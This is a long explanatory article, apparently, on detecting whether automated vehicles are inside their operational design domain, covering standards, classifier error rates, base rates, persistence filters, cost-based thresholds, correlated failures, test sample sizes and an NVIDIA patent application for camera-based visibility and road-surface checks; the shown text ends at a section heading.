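# Detecting the operational design domain with learned classifiers, and the risk of switching automation on outside it

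## What an operational design domain is and how a detector can misjudge it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers designed an automated function to handle, including road type, weather, light, speed and traffic. The idea began in the car industry, and the European aviation regulator has since adapted it for aircraft functions that use machine learning. A function may still perform well outside its ODD, but nobody has shown that it does.

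Software increasingly checks during the journey whether current conditions lie inside the operational design domain (ODD). A domain detector classifies the conditions from sensor data, and a gate uses the result, together with other checks, to permit, refuse or withdraw automation. If the detector wrongly returns "inside", the gate may let the automation run in conditions its designers excluded.

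Most of the field takes its definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021). It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables describe it. The feature works as designed only when every variable meets its criteria, so a single failed condition puts the vehicle outside the ODD.

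The same standard sorts driving automation into levels by how the human and the system divide the driving. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while engaged. At Level 3, a human must take over on request. A Level 4 system can end the trip by itself with a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and a Level 5 system has no ODD limits.

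The automation level determines whether the driver or the system is responsible for keeping use within the ODD. At Level 2, the driver decides whether conditions suit the system. SAE International describes Level 3 and Level 4 features as designed to monitor and enforce their own ODD limits and to prevent engagement outside them. However, the standard imposes no requirements, and manufacturers assign the levels to their own products. A Level 3 label therefore means that the manufacturer intends the feature to enforce its ODD limits. Legal duties to do so come from outside the standard.

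### One highway function, attribute by attribute

One of SAE International's examples is an automated driving feature for fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts such conditions into a tree of attributes. Its three main branches are scenery (things that do not move, such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (including rainfall, snowfall and illumination) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself).

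The table below sorts the freeway feature's limits in this way, including a daylight limit added for illustration, and gives a plausible source for each value.

| Attribute | Branch | Condition for the freeway feature | Where the vehicle can get the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Scenery | Fully access-controlled freeway | Digital map and satellite position |
| Lane markings | Scenery | Clearly visible | Camera and trained classifier |
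| Roadworks | Scenery | None | Map or traffic feed if up to date, otherwise camera and classifier |
| Weather | Environmental conditions | Fair | Rain sensor and thermometer in part; camera and classifier for snow or fog |
| Light | Environmental conditions | Daylight | Clock and light sensor |
| Own speed | Dynamic elements | Low | Wheel-speed sensors |
| Traffic | Dynamic elements | Slow-moving vehicles, no pedestrians | Camera or radar, and trained classifier |

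A map or a simple sensor is enough to check an attribute that is a place, a time or a physical quantity. "Good lane markings" is a judgement about how the road looks, so software has to infer it from images. Software has to infer much of the weather the same way. A thermometer reading of minus two shows that snow is possible, but not whether it has covered the lane markings.

An ODD monitor can easily omit the attributes that are harder to check. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes an experiment with a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The written ODD requires the aircraft to be within a defined approach cone, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The ODD monitor checks only the cone, using position and attitude values of the kind that satellite navigation and inertial sensors provide. It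 does not check weather or lighting because the image set had no information on them.

Engineers have only recently had a common way to write such specifications. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people at car suppliers, carmakers and related bodies. All of them accepted the SAE definition and mentioned the lack of a standard format for an ODD. ISO published its taxonomy in August 2023. ASAM (2025), an industry association that standardises automotive development tools, then released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a format that both people and machines can read. Neither the taxonomy nor the format specifies how a vehicle should detect whether it is inside its ODD, and ISO expressly leaves the monitoring requirements for ODD attributes out of its standard's scope.

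### Testing current conditions against the specification

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives domain monitoring a compact mathematical form. It starts from a list of attributes, A₁ to Aₙ, each with a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain, meaning everything the world might present, is the set of all combinations of those values:

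OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A statement constrains one attribute, and a specification joins statements with "and". Shakeri's example is a system that may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h:

Spec = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The ODD is then the subset of the operational domain that makes the specification true. The current operational domain (COD) is the combination of values that holds here and now, and monitoring amounts to one test:

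COD ∈ ODD if and only if Spec(COD) = true

Even this toy example is inconsistent at exactly 60 km/h, because the description in words includes speeds "up to" 60 while the formula includes only speeds below 60.

Once somebody has supplied the values, a computer can check mechanically whether a situation lies inside the ODD. In *VeriODD*, Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025) present a tool that translates a written ODD and a description of the current situation into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together. In their worked example, a parking assistant's ODD requires a parking space longer than 12 metres on a curve, and it excludes spaces that have a puddle or snow on the surface and also lie on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. They entered a 13-metre space on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. The solver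 found the formulas contradictory, so the situation lies outside the ODD.

Suppose the camera software had reported the surface as dry. The exclusion would no longer have applied, and the solver would have wrongly classified the situation as admissible, even though its logic was correct. The weak point is the input "snow_covered", which perception software has to supply in a moving car.

Let c be the true conditions and m the vehicle's measurement of them. The vehicle evaluates Spec(m), while safety depends on Spec(c). Shakeri leaves measurement error as an open problem and notes that a vehicle may be unable to measure some attributes at all, such as smoke. The paper's basic rule, which it calls the permissive assumption, is that any value is acceptable for an attribute the specification does not mention. A specification that does not mention smoke therefore permits driving through it.

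A word like "snow_covered" usually comes from a trained classifier. Its developers collect many road images, have people label each one "snow" or "no snow", and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as they can. The model then gives each new image a score, typically between 0 and 1, with higher scores for stronger evidence of snow. An image counts as snowy if its score is above a chosen threshold. An image that scores 0.4 would count as snowy with a threshold of 0.3 but not with a threshold of 0.5.

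Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the scores of snowy and snow-free images overlap, no setting removes both, so developers choose a compromise. Dario and colleagues set the confidence threshold of their runway detector at 0.695, the value that best balanced false detections against missed runways. The score is also easy to mistake for a probability, but neural networks often produce high scores when they are wrong.

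### The two errors and their signs

Throughout what follows, "positive" means "inside the ODD". A verdict can then stand in four relations to the truth.

| | Conditions really inside the ODD | Conditions really outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector returns "inside"** | True positive: automation is available where it should be | False-positive detection: automation may run where nobody has shown it to be safe |
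| **Detector returns "outside"** | False-negative detection: the gate withholds automation needlessly | True negative: the gate rightly withholds automation |

The convention needs care because detectors for single attributes often use the opposite one. For a snow detector, "positive" means that snow is present, so a missed snowfall is a false negative. The domain check then receives "no snow" and returns "inside", which is a false positive for the domain. If the detector mistakes spray for snow, the result is a false positive for snow and a false negative for the domain. The labels reverse only for attributes that must be absent. Lane markings must be present, so a detector that reports lines that are not there produces a false positive at both levels.

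Published figures need the same conversion. Dario and colleagues count "reject" as the positive verdict, so their false negatives are dangerous images that the monitor accepted, which correspond to false positives in the table above. They also define ground truth differently, counting an image as dangerous when the runway detector gets it wrong, whether or not the aircraft was inside its ODD.

When the conditions are joined with "and", a vehicle can be outside its ODD on a single attribute, such as snow on an otherwise ordinary freeway. The right verdict then depends on the snow check alone, because every other check correctly passes. False alarms, however, accumulate across checks. If five checks each independently raised a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one would do so about 4.9% of the time. This gives developers a reason to relax individual thresholds, and each relaxation makes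 a false-positive detection more likely.

### How automation comes to operate outside its domain

Automation can run outside its ODD without a detector error, because some systems don't check the ODD before switching on, even when the owner's manual states it precisely. SAE International leaves the decision to engage a Level 2 feature to the driver, so a manufacturer can sell a highway assistant that also switches on in a town centre and still match the standard's description of Level 2.

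Where a gate exists, its detector can be wrong in two situations, which need different tests. In a false-positive activation, someone requests automation while the vehicle is outside the ODD, the detector returns "inside", and the system switches on. Refusing would have been simple, because a human was already driving. In a missed exit, automation starts inside the ODD, conditions then leave it, and the detector keeps returning "inside". By then the automation is driving, and at Level 3 or above the human may have stopped watching the road.

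A missed exit from the ODD is also harder to define, because snowfall thickens over minutes and lane lines fade and return, so somebody has to decide when a change counts. A detector that reacted to every faded line would interrupt constantly, but one that waited too long would miss the exit. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 highway feature that requires visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the feature relies on its map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead, and this does not count as leaving the ODD. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts the human to take over. The standard doesn't specify how many seconds or metres separate the two cases, and Shakeri likewise leaves conditions that fail for a limited time to future work.

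Finally, the system can respond badly even when the detector is right. A Level 3 car may recognise that it is leaving its ODD but ask for help too late for the human to react. SAE International also describes a traffic-jam feature whose ODD ends when the traffic clears. If the human ignores the request to take over, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lamps on, which is dangerous on a freeway where traffic has just sped up.

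These cases need different fixes. A better snow classifier won't help a car that has no gate, and it won't make a late takeover request arrive sooner. Tests also have to cover conditions outside the ODD. ISO advises developers to include such scenarios, which can show whether the system activates and deactivates when it should.

### Written domain, training data and the region where the model works

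Strictly, the ODD is the written description of the conditions in which the designers intended the automation to operate, though so far the term has stood for the conditions in which automation works well. The model's training data covers a different set of conditions, and the trained model gives correct answers in yet another.

Written ODDs are necessarily coarse. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) points out that an engineer can list the lanes, signs and weather of an intersection but cannot specify every combination of pixels a camera might record there. SAE International notes that manufacturers sometimes set an ODD's limits for business reasons, such as revenue potential, so a function may also work well in places its ODD excludes.

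Training data can include examples from outside the written ODD. Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 training images of runways with their ODD and found that only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it. They removed the rest before training. If they had kept those images, a monitor that learned what is normal from the full set would have treated many approaches outside the ODD as familiar.

Training data can also fail to cover the whole ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. The data can also lack objects that are new to the roads. Electric scooters now share city streets with cars, but Abrecht and colleagues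 observe that many detection datasets do not contain them, so a model would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians.

A model can fail even where the ODD and the training data agree. In the example from Hodge and colleagues, developers tune the training settings for the best overall score, and the resulting model happens not to learn one particular sign. A check of the written boundary can miss a model's errors. In the landing experiment, the runway detector made errors on about 20% of the test images. The monitor for the approach cone used each image's recorded position, not the image itself, so it could not have misread the image. Even so, it accepted images on which the detector was wrong, and these made up 15.6% of the test set.

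Models also succeed on inputs unlike their training data, so unfamiliarity is a poor sign of error. It is no better as a sign that a system has left its ODD, although the literature often uses one term for both. Hodge and colleagues use out-of-distribution detection, the search for inputs unlike the training data, to recognise when a system has left its ODD. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for detecting unfamiliar inputs that are still inside the ODD. Under the narrower usage, a detector would be correct to flag an unusual but permitted tunnel, but a domain detector that rejected the tunnel would have produced a false negative, because the tunnel is inside the ODD.

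## Worked example: a classifier that decides when highway automation may be switched on

Suppose a carmaker sells a feature that drives on freeways in clear weather. When the driver presses a button to request it, a camera classifier judges whether conditions are inside the ODD, and the gate switches the feature on if they are judged to be inside. In testing, the gate accepts 95% of requests made inside the ODD and wrongly accepts 2% of those made outside it. The car and its numbers are made up for illustration, and results from real studies are given with their sources.

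### The share of activations that are outside

The 2% is easy to misread. It is the share of outside requests that the gate admits, while the carmaker needs to know what share of activations happen outside the ODD. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. If π is the share of requests that come from outside, then

share of activations outside = 0.02π / (0.02π + 0.95(1 − π))

The table applies the formula to 10,000 requests.

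| Requests from outside the ODD | Correct admissions | Wrong admissions | Share of activations outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,025 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2.1% |
| 90% | 950 | 180 | 15.9% |

With the same classifier in every row, changes in drivers' behaviour alone raise the share of activations outside the ODD from about one in 900 to almost one in six.

This argument has long been used in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces it to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Because intrusions are rare, even a small error rate on harmless traffic can produce more false alarms than real ones. The carmaker, by contrast, benefits as long as requests from outside the ODD stay rare.

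A test set cannot show whether they do, because its mix of images depends on what the developers collected. Maps give a rough idea, and Kaiser, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains*, discuss measures such as the percentage of a region's road network that lies inside an ODD. But drivers don't press the button evenly across the network. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study of Tesla owners, 48 people described using the Autopilot driver assistance system in conditions it was not designed for. One had noticed "very quickly" that it worked on roads other than freeways. A carmaker can lower π by checking a map first and refusing every request made off a freeway, so that the camera is needed only to check the weather.

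Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured the same effect with financial data in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. Their detector scans the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and treats each one as an economic announcement. Official calendars show which detections matched real announcements. On dates that all had an announcement, none of the detections was false. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had an announcement, 9% of detections were false. On a broader set of business days, about 10% of which had an announcement, 82% of detections were false. Averaging the detector's precision on the first two sets would have predicted that 95.5% of detections in the third were real. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, and the actual figure was 18.3%.

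The detector's hit rate changed too, from 90% of the real announcements in the first set to about two-thirds in the third, by Huang and colleagues' counts. The carmaker's 2% could shift in the same way, because it averages many kinds of conditions outside the operational design domain. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of scenes with deep snow and 11% of scenes with thin slush. A test set with nine deep-snow scenes for every slush scene gives the advertised 2%. If drivers meet the two equally often, the real rate is 6%.

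### Repeated checks and persistence filters

A detector that runs continuously produces many verdicts, and the error rate then depends on how the gate combines them. Suppose the car is outside its ODD, the classifier checks once a second, and a single "inside" verdict is enough to make the feature available. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong admission in 60 checks is

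1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

So a 2% error rate per check becomes a 70% chance of at least one error per minute. Errors accumulate in the same way when a driver keeps pressing the button after each refusal. Developers therefore need to state the error rate for a whole trip or a whole request. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which designs monitors for a type of mathematical safety certificate, takes this approach with false alarms, bounding their rate over all sampling times together, not just for each sampled state.

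The usual remedy is a persistence filter, which changes the gate's output only after several successive results agree. If the gate requires three "inside" results in a row and errors are independent, the probability of three consecutive errors is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Over the same 60 checks, the chance of a wrong admission falls from 70% to about 0.05%. For drivers inside the ODD, the first three checks all succeed 86% of the time; otherwise, they must wait a little longer.

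Both calculations assume independence, which is unrealistic for a camera because successive frames show almost the same road in the same light through the same dirty windscreen. If the classifier mistakes slush for wet asphalt in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose a wrong "inside" is followed by another 90% of the time. Three in a row then have a probability of 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 1.6%, about 2,000 times the independent figure. In the extreme case, the classifier is always wrong in 2% of places and always right elsewhere. Sixty checks are then no more dangerous than one, but the filter doesn't reduce the risk.

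Two studies show why average error rates per frame can mislead. *The missing link* (2021) develops a safety argument for a perception component, using the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic. If the car misplaces an oncoming vehicle in a series of frames, it can misjudge the vehicle's speed and make a dangerous turn. The argument therefore needs a formula that links errors in single frames to errors in sequences, and this formula can change with conditions such as precipitation. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its sensors sometimes missed. More frequent detection reduced collisions only until the sensors detected the vehicle about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more than the detection rate.

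Persistence filters also delay the response when the car leaves its ODD. If a filter waits for three "outside" verdicts one second apart, a car at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres between the first and the third. Faster checks shorten the wait but make consecutive frames more alike. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, give the example of a perception module that runs at 10 frames per second and continuously misses an object. If the monitor takes too long to detect the error, even full braking may not prevent a collision.

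Removing the filter would be worse for the imaginary car. Inside the ODD, 5% of its checks wrongly return "outside". If each of these ended automation, a driver would have to take over every 20 seconds on average. Requiring three "outside" results in a row extends this to about 2.3 hours, again if errors are independent. The carmaker can use a longer confirmation period for switching automation on than for switching it off, because a human is already driving while the car waits to switch it on.

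### A threshold derived from costs

The 95% and 2% rates follow from a threshold on the classifier's score, and the carmaker has to justify where it sits. One way is to compare the expected costs of admission and refusal. Let p be the probability that conditions are outside the ODD, given everything the car has measured. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong admission and C_FN the cost of a wrong refusal, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Admission then has an expected cost of p × C_FP, and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FN. Admission is cheaper when

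p < C_FN / (C_FN + C_FP)

If a wrong admission is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the gate should admit only when p is below 1/101 (just under 1%). If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is just under 0.1%.

Comparing these limits with the base-rate table shows when an "inside" verdict is enough to justify admission. If a wrong admission is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the verdict is enough when 5% of requests come from outside, because the probability of being outside is then 0.11%. When half of requests come from outside, that probability is about 2%, and the gate should refuse despite the verdict. If a wrong admission is 1,000 times as bad, even the 0.11% probability is slightly above the limit, and the carmaker would need a stricter score threshold or a second source of evidence.

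The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 1% of the images given a 1% probability of being outside the domain really are outside it. Raw scores seldom have this property, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns against using them unmodified to detect failures. Developers can fit a correction by comparing scores with outcomes on images they kept out of training. At a limit of 0.1%, however, only about one image in 1,000 should be outside the domain, so checking the correction takes many thousands of images with scores near that limit.

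Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose developers calibrate the classifier where 5% of requests come from outside the operational design domain, and the car then operates where half do. The odds of being outside are 19 times as high, so an output of 0.1% should be about 1.9%. A known change in the base rate is easy to correct, but a change in the conditions themselves is harder. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) shows why for robots that switch to a backup plan when a monitor detects a perception fault. Its upper bound on the chance of missing a fault is the sum of three terms. Developers choose one term, and another shrinks as they add calibration examples. The third is the statistical distance between the faults in calibration and the faults in operation, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce.

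*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) uses probability thresholds for a related purpose. Its controller forecasts the probability that the car will be outside its ODD a few seconds ahead, for example after ten half-second steps. It issues a standard warning above a lower threshold and a critical warning above a higher one. During automated driving, exceeding the higher threshold leads to a takeover request or an emergency stop. If a driver requests automation while the forecast is above that threshold, the controller does not start normal automated driving.

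The two levels fit the cost rule, since a needless warning does less harm than a needless refusal and so deserves a lower threshold, but their values do not come from the rule. In their simulation, Ríos Insua and colleagues raise an alarm when the forecast probability exceeds 25% for a puddle or 15% for a rock. If these thresholds were used as limits for admission, they would imply that a wrong admission is only about three to six times as harmful as a wrong refusal. In the simulation, though, an alarm only prompts the controller to compare the expected results of automated and manual driving. Ríos Insua and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and leave optimising them to future research.

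### Why a false-positive detection is a distinct hazard

Allowing automation to be switched on outside its operational design domain differs from an ordinary fault in the driving software in four ways. These differences make the penalty for this error, C_FP, both large and hard to estimate.

A false positive gives the automation control outside the ODD, where the carmaker's safety evidence does not apply because its tests, simulations and failure rates describe driving inside the ODD. Subramanian and Büker (2024) argue in *Study of Contactless Computer Vision-Based Road Condition Estimation Methods* that the system's behaviour outside the ODD is unpredictable, so operation there may fall among the "unknown unsafe" scenarios of ISO 21448, a safety standard for functions that can cause harm without any component breaking. An ordinary lane-keeping error inside the ODD at least occurs in the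 kind of driving the carmaker has sampled.

The error also triggers no alarm, because the detector that should have raised one has output "inside". Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use "silent failure" for cases in which automation fails without alerting the driver, for instance because it has reached a limit that it cannot recognise. In their simulator, a car on a bend began to drift at a rate that varied between trials. People took longer to respond when the drift was gentler, and a mental task also affected their responses. A model they fitted to the results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

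*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested how drivers respond when a system they have grown used to fails silently. The 45 participants each made five simulated commutes with Level 2 automation and a driver monitoring system that warned them if they looked away for too long. Near the end of the fifth commute, the car failed to react to a 10 km/h sign and a construction barricade, while the display still showed the system as active. At the local speed, drivers had almost six seconds between the sign and the barricade. Three hit the barricade, and another nine came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

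When the classifier wrongly makes the feature available, drivers also get false information about the conditions. A driver who cannot remember the manual's weather limits may reasonably infer from a lit symbol that conditions are suitable. One person in the Tesla interviews used Autopilot on city streets without having realised that it was meant for highways. In that case no check prevented activation, but a driver could draw the same wrong conclusion from a false positive in a car that does have a gate. The false positive may be more persuasive, because the driver has seen the gate block activation on other occasions.

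Finally, the detector and the driving function may fail for the same reason. Thin snow that hides the lane markings can lead the classifier to accept the scene and the lane-keeping software to follow a tyre track. Both may use the same camera, and both may have learned from training images with too little slush. Suppose each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, they coincide with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. With a correlation of ρ between them, the probability is

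P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this gives a joint failure probability of about 0.5%, 50 times as high as under independence. When the detector fails, the driving function also fails about half the time, instead of 1% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure 11 times as likely.

Designers of safety monitors often assume that the monitor and the system it guards fail independently, or limit their guarantees to cases where they do. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) concerns designs in which a simple, verifiable safety layer guards a machine-learning layer. It lets the safety layer use information from the machine-learning layer, but keeps the original guarantee only under an explicit independence condition. There is little reason to assume independence when a domain classifier shares a camera and training images with the lane-keeping software. A road-temperature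 sensor or a weather service would fail for different reasons, so adding one may help more than adding a second camera-based neural network.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) is more reassuring. In its model, the driving policy (the software that decides how to manoeuvre) fails more often when perception has already failed, but the combination has little effect on safety because the chosen parameters make perception failures rare. That assumption may be reasonable inside an ODD, but the carmaker has no measured failure rate to put into the model for driving outside it.

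### Objections

A gate designed to avoid false positives may refuse too often. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) holds that a good monitor should make a system safer without reducing its ability to do its job, and proposes measuring both effects. The reduction in ability can be severe. Subramanian and Büker describe a monitor for laser-based positioning that its developers tested in simulation. Every "in ODD" verdict was right, but about three in four "out of ODD" verdicts were needless (only 23.54% were right).

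Needless interruptions can cause harm as well as annoyance. In the simulation by Ríos Insua and colleagues, every crash happened while a distracted human was driving. When they changed the thresholds so that people spent less time in control, crashes and skids fell substantially. But the simulated car detected every rock perfectly from three road cells away, so the results don't measure the risk of leaving control with automation that has misread the road.

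*Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* explains that a false alert can also damage a warning system's credibility and make people less likely to comply next time. The evidence on how much reliability matters is mixed. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both high-reliability and low-reliability cues.

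These harms belong in C_FN, and they are much larger for a withdrawal than for a refusal. After a refusal, the driver simply keeps driving. Withdrawing automation mid-trip forces a takeover, and if the driver does not respond, the car may stop on a freeway. If a wrong refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, a needless takeover as 20 and a wrong "inside" as 1,000, the rule limits the probability of being outside the domain to 0.1% for switching on and about 2% for staying on. The objection therefore supports a more tolerant threshold once automation is running, but it does not weaken the case for a strict entry check.

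Correct refusals can improve safety later. In a study by Nkusi and colleagues, the automation announced five limits per drive to one group of participants and none to the other. When the automation failed silently at the end, the group that had received announcements reacted sooner, and the difference was statistically significant. That group had one collision among 23 people, against two among 22 in the other group, but these counts are too small to compare. Nkusi and colleagues recommend erring towards too many warnings of possible limits. The limits announced in their study were real features of the simulated system, so the result does not show that false alarms have the same benefit.

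Another objection is that a supervising driver can catch the error. Drivers describe doing so in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, including one who grabbed the wheel and braked when the car was about to drive into a building. These accounts show that people can intervene in time, but not how often they do, because nobody counts the cases that went unnoticed. In the Munich study, 42 of 45 drivers avoided the barricade, but it was easy to see on a straight approach. Drivers did much worse in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, where a Level 2 function reached its limit in a bend on a simulated country road and none of the 32 drivers kept the car in its lane.

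At Level 2, supervision thus lowers the expected cost of a false positive by an amount that depends on the road and the failure. If drivers prevented 14 of every 15 crashes, a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 would fall to about 67 to 1, and the admission limit would rise from 0.1% to 1.5%. At Level 3, the carmaker cannot assume this reduction, because the driver may look away until the system requests a takeover, and the system does not request one after a false positive.

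The function can work well in some places that the written ODD excludes, so most of the imaginary car's wrong admissions might end without incident. But a small share of activations can still cause a large share of crashes. Suppose that one automated trip in a million ends in a crash inside the ODD and one in 1,000 outside it. With 10 million requests, 5% of them from outside the ODD, the gate admits about 9 million trips inside it and 10,000 outside. These trips lead to about 9 and 10 crashes respectively, so about 0.1% of the activations cause more than half of the crashes.

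The calculation depends on the invented crash rate of one in 1,000 outside the ODD. If the true rate were one in 100,000, false positives would add only 0.1 crashes to the 9, and the carmaker could reasonably widen the ODD. It would have to test out there to measure the rate. Until then, a large C_FP reflects uncertainty about that rate as much as known danger.

### How many trials it takes

An error rate of 2% is too high for most of the cost ratios above. Suppose the carmaker aims to wrongly admit fewer than one in 10,000 requests made outside the ODD. If the gate still admits 95% of requests made inside the ODD, only about 0.01% of activations will be outside it, even if half of all requests are.

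Supporting that claim takes many trials. If the true error rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

The carmaker therefore needs about 30,000 independent trials outside the ODD with no wrong admissions. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000. For comparison, 149 error-free trials are enough to support a rate below 2%.

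The number of trials required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certification scheme for AI, notes that developers can calculate the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. Applying it directly to the target of one in 10,000 would require about 150 million error-free trials. For independent pass-or-fail trials, the exact calculation requires far fewer because it accounts for results varying less when errors are rare.

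Independent trials are hard to collect. A half-hour drive through snow at 30 frames a second yields 54,000 images, but they share one road, one storm and one camera, and may amount to only a handful of independent trials. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which drivers will try to switch the automation on, so 30,000 snow scenes provide no evidence about how the classifier handles smoke.

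Such trials accumulate slowly in ordinary use. If 5% of requests come from outside the ODD, the carmaker would have to collect about 600,000 requests to get 30,000 from outside it, and someone would have to establish the true conditions for each one. Retraining the classifier changes its errors, so the carmaker would need to repeat the trials on the new version.

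## NVIDIA's camera networks for checking visibility, road surface and scene type

The imaginary car used one classifier that returned "inside" or "outside" for the whole scene. Developers can instead estimate each attribute of the ODD separately and use a rule to decide whether the car is inside it. They can then see which attribute caused a refusal, and change the ODD without retraining every classifier. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also sells computers and software for automated vehicles, described such a design in a patent application, *Deep Learning Based Operational Domain Verification Using Camera-Based Inputs* (2023). A neural network estimates several attributes from camera images, and a rule turns the estimates into a permitted level of automation. The patent application is not evidence that any car uses the design or that the design works.

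### From camera images to a permitted level

The main input is camera images, though the application also allows radar, lidar (laser ranging) and simulated images. A shared "trunk" of network layers picks out visual patterns in each image, and several output "heads" process those patterns in parallel, each trained to make a different estimate.

| Output | Example values |
|---|---|
| Camera blindness | A mask that marks the unusable parts of the image |
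| Type of blindness | Blocked, blurred or reflecting, with causes such as rain, glare, mud or a broken lens |
| Illumination | Amount of light |
| Path surface | Dry, wet, snowy, icy |
| Visibility distance | Furthest distance at which the sensor can make out objects |
| Scene type | Tunnel, construction zone, toll plaza, blocked lane |
| Distance to the scene | Metres to the tunnel, toll plaza and so on |

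Unlike the other estimates, camera blindness describes the car's own sensor. When there is mud on the lens, conditions may well be inside the ODD, but the other estimates are worthless. If the network classifies an image as unusable, the system can disregard it, drop to Level 0 and return control to the driver.

Visibility distance has the most detailed rule. The application sorts it into five bands, each with its own permitted functions.

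| Visibility band | Typical weather | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Extreme fog, blowing or heavy snow | Low-speed safety functions up to Level 2, below a set speed such as 25 km/h |
| Low | Dense fog | The same, plus parking functions up to Level 2 |
| Medium (100 m to 1 km) | Moderate fog or rain | Driving functions in which a human supervises |
| High (1 to 4 km) | Haze, drizzle | Also Level 3 and Level 4 parking |
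| Clear (over 4 km) | Up to the sensor's maximum range | Also Level 3 highway driving |

The numbers are examples, and some are inconsistent. The two lowest bands have the same printed range, 10 to 100 metres. Under another passage, full Level 3 and Level 4 tasks are allowed from 1,000 metres, while the bands restrict Level 3 highway driving to visibility above 4,000 metres. A carmaker could therefore permit highway automation in drizzle under the 1,000-metre limit but not under the bands. The gate's safety depends on such limits as much as on the network, and a carmaker would have to justify them with its own tests.

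The application proposes combining all the outputs using predefined weights, with the highest on camera blindness, but gives no values or formula. A post-processor can also smooth the outputs over neighbouring frames, which adds the same delay as a persistence filter.

### Making the training labels

The network learns from images labelled by people, software or both. Labels for the distance to a tunnel are fairly objective. An annotator marks the frames in which the car is inside the tunnel as zero. For earlier frames, the annotator works back from the entrance, adding up the distances between successive frames, which come from satellite positioning and motion sensors.

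Visibility is harder to label. In the application's example, a picture taken in heavy rain, the furthest visible object is another vehicle. The distance to that vehicle, measured by lidar or radar, becomes the visibility label. The annotator may increase it if the road is visible beyond the vehicle, or reduce it if the vehicle is blurred. An empty road has no such vehicle, and automotive lidar typically reaches only a few hundred metres, so labels for the bands above 1 km need another source.

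Labelling mistakes are hard to find afterwards. If annotators consistently overestimate visibility in fog, the network learns to overestimate it too, and its overestimates count as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

### From blocked pixels to usable distance

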